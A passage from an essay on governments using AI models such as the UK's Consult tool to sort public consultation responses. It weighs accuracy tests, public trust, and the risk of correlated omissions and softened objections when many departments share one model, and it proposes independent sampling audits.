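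The evidence on quality is mixed. In a test described in Consult's record, two policy advisers and Consult each labelled 600 responses, and a senior adviser decided the right answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The UK government points out that these figures count partly correct answers as wrong. Consult took three minutes instead of six hours, and the advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in about 2.4% of cases. Consult did better in later tests, but the reviewers in those tests saw its answers first.

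People seem willing to accept such tools under some conditions. Research by the Department for Transport in 2023 found that participants were generally comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, partly because humans would still write the final report. The department also cites a national survey in which only 30% of adults said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks.

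In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that governments need AI because they already collect far more public input than they can absorb. But she also wants people to be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and contest how it represents them.

Syed and colleagues limit their argument to binding votes, so the two sides conflict directly only when a list has automatic consequences, like Munich's shortlist of the 20 most-liked proposals. If a model chose which proposals people saw in Munich, no official would later review the shortlist for mistakes, which is a strong reason to use a rule that anyone can recompute. In an ordinary consultation, officials can go back to the comments. A well-tested model may be good enough for that, if people outside the department can also read the comments and someone has to respond to any omissions they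 find.

### When many public bodies use the same model

If the UK rolls out Consult as planned, one tool could soon sort the responses to a large share of the country's consultations. A mistake that would affect one department's report today could then affect every department's reports.

Suppose night workers respond to consultations held by ten departments, and any tool has a 10% chance of omitting their responses. If the departments use ten unrelated tools, on average one report will omit the night workers and nine will include them. The chance that all ten omit them is one in ten billion. If the departments share one tool, that chance is 10%. The average number of omissions is the same in both cases, but if the shared tool omits the night workers, no other report will reveal the gap.

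Models from different companies share some preferences, so buying from several suppliers offers only partial protection against bias. Using several models from one company offers less. The Department for Transport assigns themes by a majority vote among models, but they all belong to Google's Gemini family, so the vote can't correct a bias that the whole family shares.

According to the UK government, Consult records separately whether each response supports the proposal, then rewords themes that express a position so that they sound neutral. For example, "This cut puts nurses in danger" might become "safety at night". This makes the themes easier to count, but it would soften strong objections in the same way for every department that uses the tool. In Consult's record, the answer to whether an external supplier is involved is "No", although the record lists an OpenAI model running on Microsoft's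 cloud service. Readers therefore can't tell from that answer how many public bodies depend on the same company.

Sharing a tool also has advantages. A small council can't afford the tests that the central government has run on Consult, and one correction to the shared code can help every department. Departments often used to pay private firms to analyse responses, which spread the risk across more methods, but each firm had its own blind spots.

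The government could use that central position to look for omissions that recur across consultations. For each consultation, it could have a second company's model and a few people label the same random sample of responses, without seeing Consult's answers. A gap that would look like chance in one sample, such as two missed comments about night work, would be hard to dismiss if it appeared in 30 consultations.
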